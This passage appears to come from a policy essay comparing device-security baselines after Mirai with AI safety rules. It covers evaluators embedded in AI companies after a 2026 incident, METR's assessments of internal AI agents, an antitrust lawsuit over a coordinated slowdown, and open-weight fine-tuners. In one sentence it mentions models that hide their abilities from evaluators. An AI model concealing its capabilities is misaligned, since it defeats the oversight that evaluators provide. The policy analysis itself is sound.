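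There is some evidence for such a race. Anthropic promised on 12 September to bring in embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. But the device market suggests that the race has limits. Careful camera makers showed for years that unique passwords were cheap and practical, and careless makers still didn't copy them. Competitors are most likely to follow when customers or journalists can see how companies differ, and few people can compare two companies' precautions against a model that hides its abilities.

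### After the Hugging Face incident

The AI industry reacted to its own visible disaster, the Hugging Face incident, much faster than governments reacted to the Mirai botnet attacks. Britain took about two years to publish a voluntary code. METR published its investigation of the incident on 26 August 2026, and within three months OpenAI and Anthropic both had evaluators working inside the company or under contract. Both companies also reported slowing down a stage of training in which models learn from rewards.

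The reaction also began to fade quickly. The pilot came only nine weeks after Altman promised "employee level" access, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found it much more restrictive than that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but agrees that the pilot falls short of the pledge. OpenAI presented the pilot as meeting a weaker promise, the voluntary accord with the White House. OpenAI could still widen access later, and the pilot is more than any law required.

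Disasters also direct attention to whatever has just gone wrong. The British code put passwords first because of Mirai, although a variant of Mirai soon spread through a software flaw instead. The Hugging Face incident has directed attention to agents inside AI companies. That attention is overdue, but a rule that covered only those agents wouldn't address a customer who wants help with a pathogen. A disaster also doesn't guarantee a law. President Trump rejected the industry leaders' calls for regulation in September.

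### Few producers and antitrust law

Frontier AI developers are easier to check than device makers because there are few of them. In early 2026 METR ran a month-long assessment of the risk from AI agents used inside the companies that develop them, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part (METR, 2026, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*). British researchers who telephoned device makers in February and March 2024 reached only 33 of 394.

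Belonging to an industry association may also help companies keep their promises. Wang and colleagues found that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum met 74 percent of the White House indicators on average, while the other ten companies met 41 percent. The forum publishes advice on safety frameworks, which may have helped. But its members are among the richest companies in the sample and have the most staff to write public documents, so membership probably explains only part of the gap.

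A small group of competitors can also get into legal trouble by cooperating. If camera makers met privately and agreed to spend £1 more on each camera and raise their prices to match, they could face an antitrust case, even though a law could require the same spending.

Four subscribers to AI services made this kind of claim on 18 September 2026, when they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California on behalf of themselves and other subscribers. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development and that this would make subscriptions less valuable, according to *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (Associated Press, 2026). Their main evidence is that Amodei published an essay on 12 September calling for a coordinated slowdown and that leaders of the other companies publicly agreed the same day.

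This looks like a thin basis for a case, since people can endorse an essay without making a deal. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several AI companies asked governments to act and described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down. But the plaintiffs say they don't object to companies asking for regulation. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own either, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, though the pressure described in July makes that unattractive.

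The case could discourage useful cooperation even if it fails, because a cautious lawyer may tell a company to avoid any joint discussion of safety. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver for some safety conversations, while Altman said OpenAI needn't wait for one. Each may be right about a different kind of cooperation. Agreeing on how fast to develop models directly limits competition, so a waiver or a law would be valuable for that. Publishing a test that any company may use is much safer legally. Cotra notes that researchers already learn about competitors' methods mainly from public reports, because sharing details privately is difficult.

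### Where the comparison with devices fails

There are only a handful of frontier developers, so a regulator could send a team to each company and write rules for each model. Nobody could do that for 491 makers of home devices. This is a good argument for asking more of frontier developers than a baseline requires, even if it may make a minimum list seem unnecessary.

But it leaves out the many smaller firms that adapt open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Such a firm might train a downloaded model on its own customer records and sell the result as an assistant for dentists. Like a small camera maker that uses a supplier's chip, the firm may understand little about the part it builds on, and no regulator has time to visit it. Most of the new state duties don't apply to it, because its revenue is far below $500 million.

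A short baseline would suit these firms. They could name the model they started from, publish a contact for reports of flaws, and test whether their changes removed the model's safeguards. The behavior of consumer device makers suggests that many would ignore a voluntary version, especially those that sell only through online marketplaces. The baseline also couldn't undo a dangerous release. A company can sometimes patch devices remotely, as Deutsche Telekom did with its customers' routers, but a developer can't recall weights that thousands of people have copied. Duties concerning what an open-weight model can do therefore have to fall on the original developer, before release.

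The speed of change is a bigger problem. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that the length of the (mostly software) tasks AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows almost sevenfold in the ten months that ETSI took to turn the British AI code into a European Standard. Kinniment and colleagues also find that capabilities are getting harder to measure, so if a committee set a numerical limit, both the limit and the test for it could be out of date by the time of the vote.

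A common approach is to write duties that don't depend on a particular capability, such as testing every new model before using it inside the company. These duties stay relevant for a long time, as the rule against default passwords has through many generations of cameras. Companies can then update the details in their own frameworks, as they already do. In its August report alone, Anthropic revised its thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons. But Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a weaker promise unless companies publish what they changed and why. California already requires companies to explain material changes, and other governments could adopt the same requirement with little effort.

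The comparison between device security and AI safety is weakest for rare, extreme harms. A botnet's power depends on how many devices it infects, so a baseline for cameras can do a lot of good even if many makers ignore it. Mirai infected 600,000 devices at its peak. If nine in ten of those had been secure, the botnet would have had 60,000, and its attacks would have been far smaller. But if nine in ten frontier developers refuse to release a model that helps people make a biological weapon and the tenth releases one, most of the danger remains. Even 90 percent uptake of an AI safety standard might therefore be close to useless against this kind of harm.

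This is a strong reason not to rely on voluntary uptake for the most severe risks, but a list can still help with ordinary failures that lead to severe ones, such as badly protected weights. A list can't cover a danger that nobody has thought of, but it can require companies to look for unknown dangers, which few have promised to do. Stelling and colleagues gave most of the twelve frameworks a score near zero for finding unknown risks. A provision could, for example, give an outside team four weeks with each new model before its developer uses it widely, and let the team decide what to look for. An official could easily check that the team got its four weeks.
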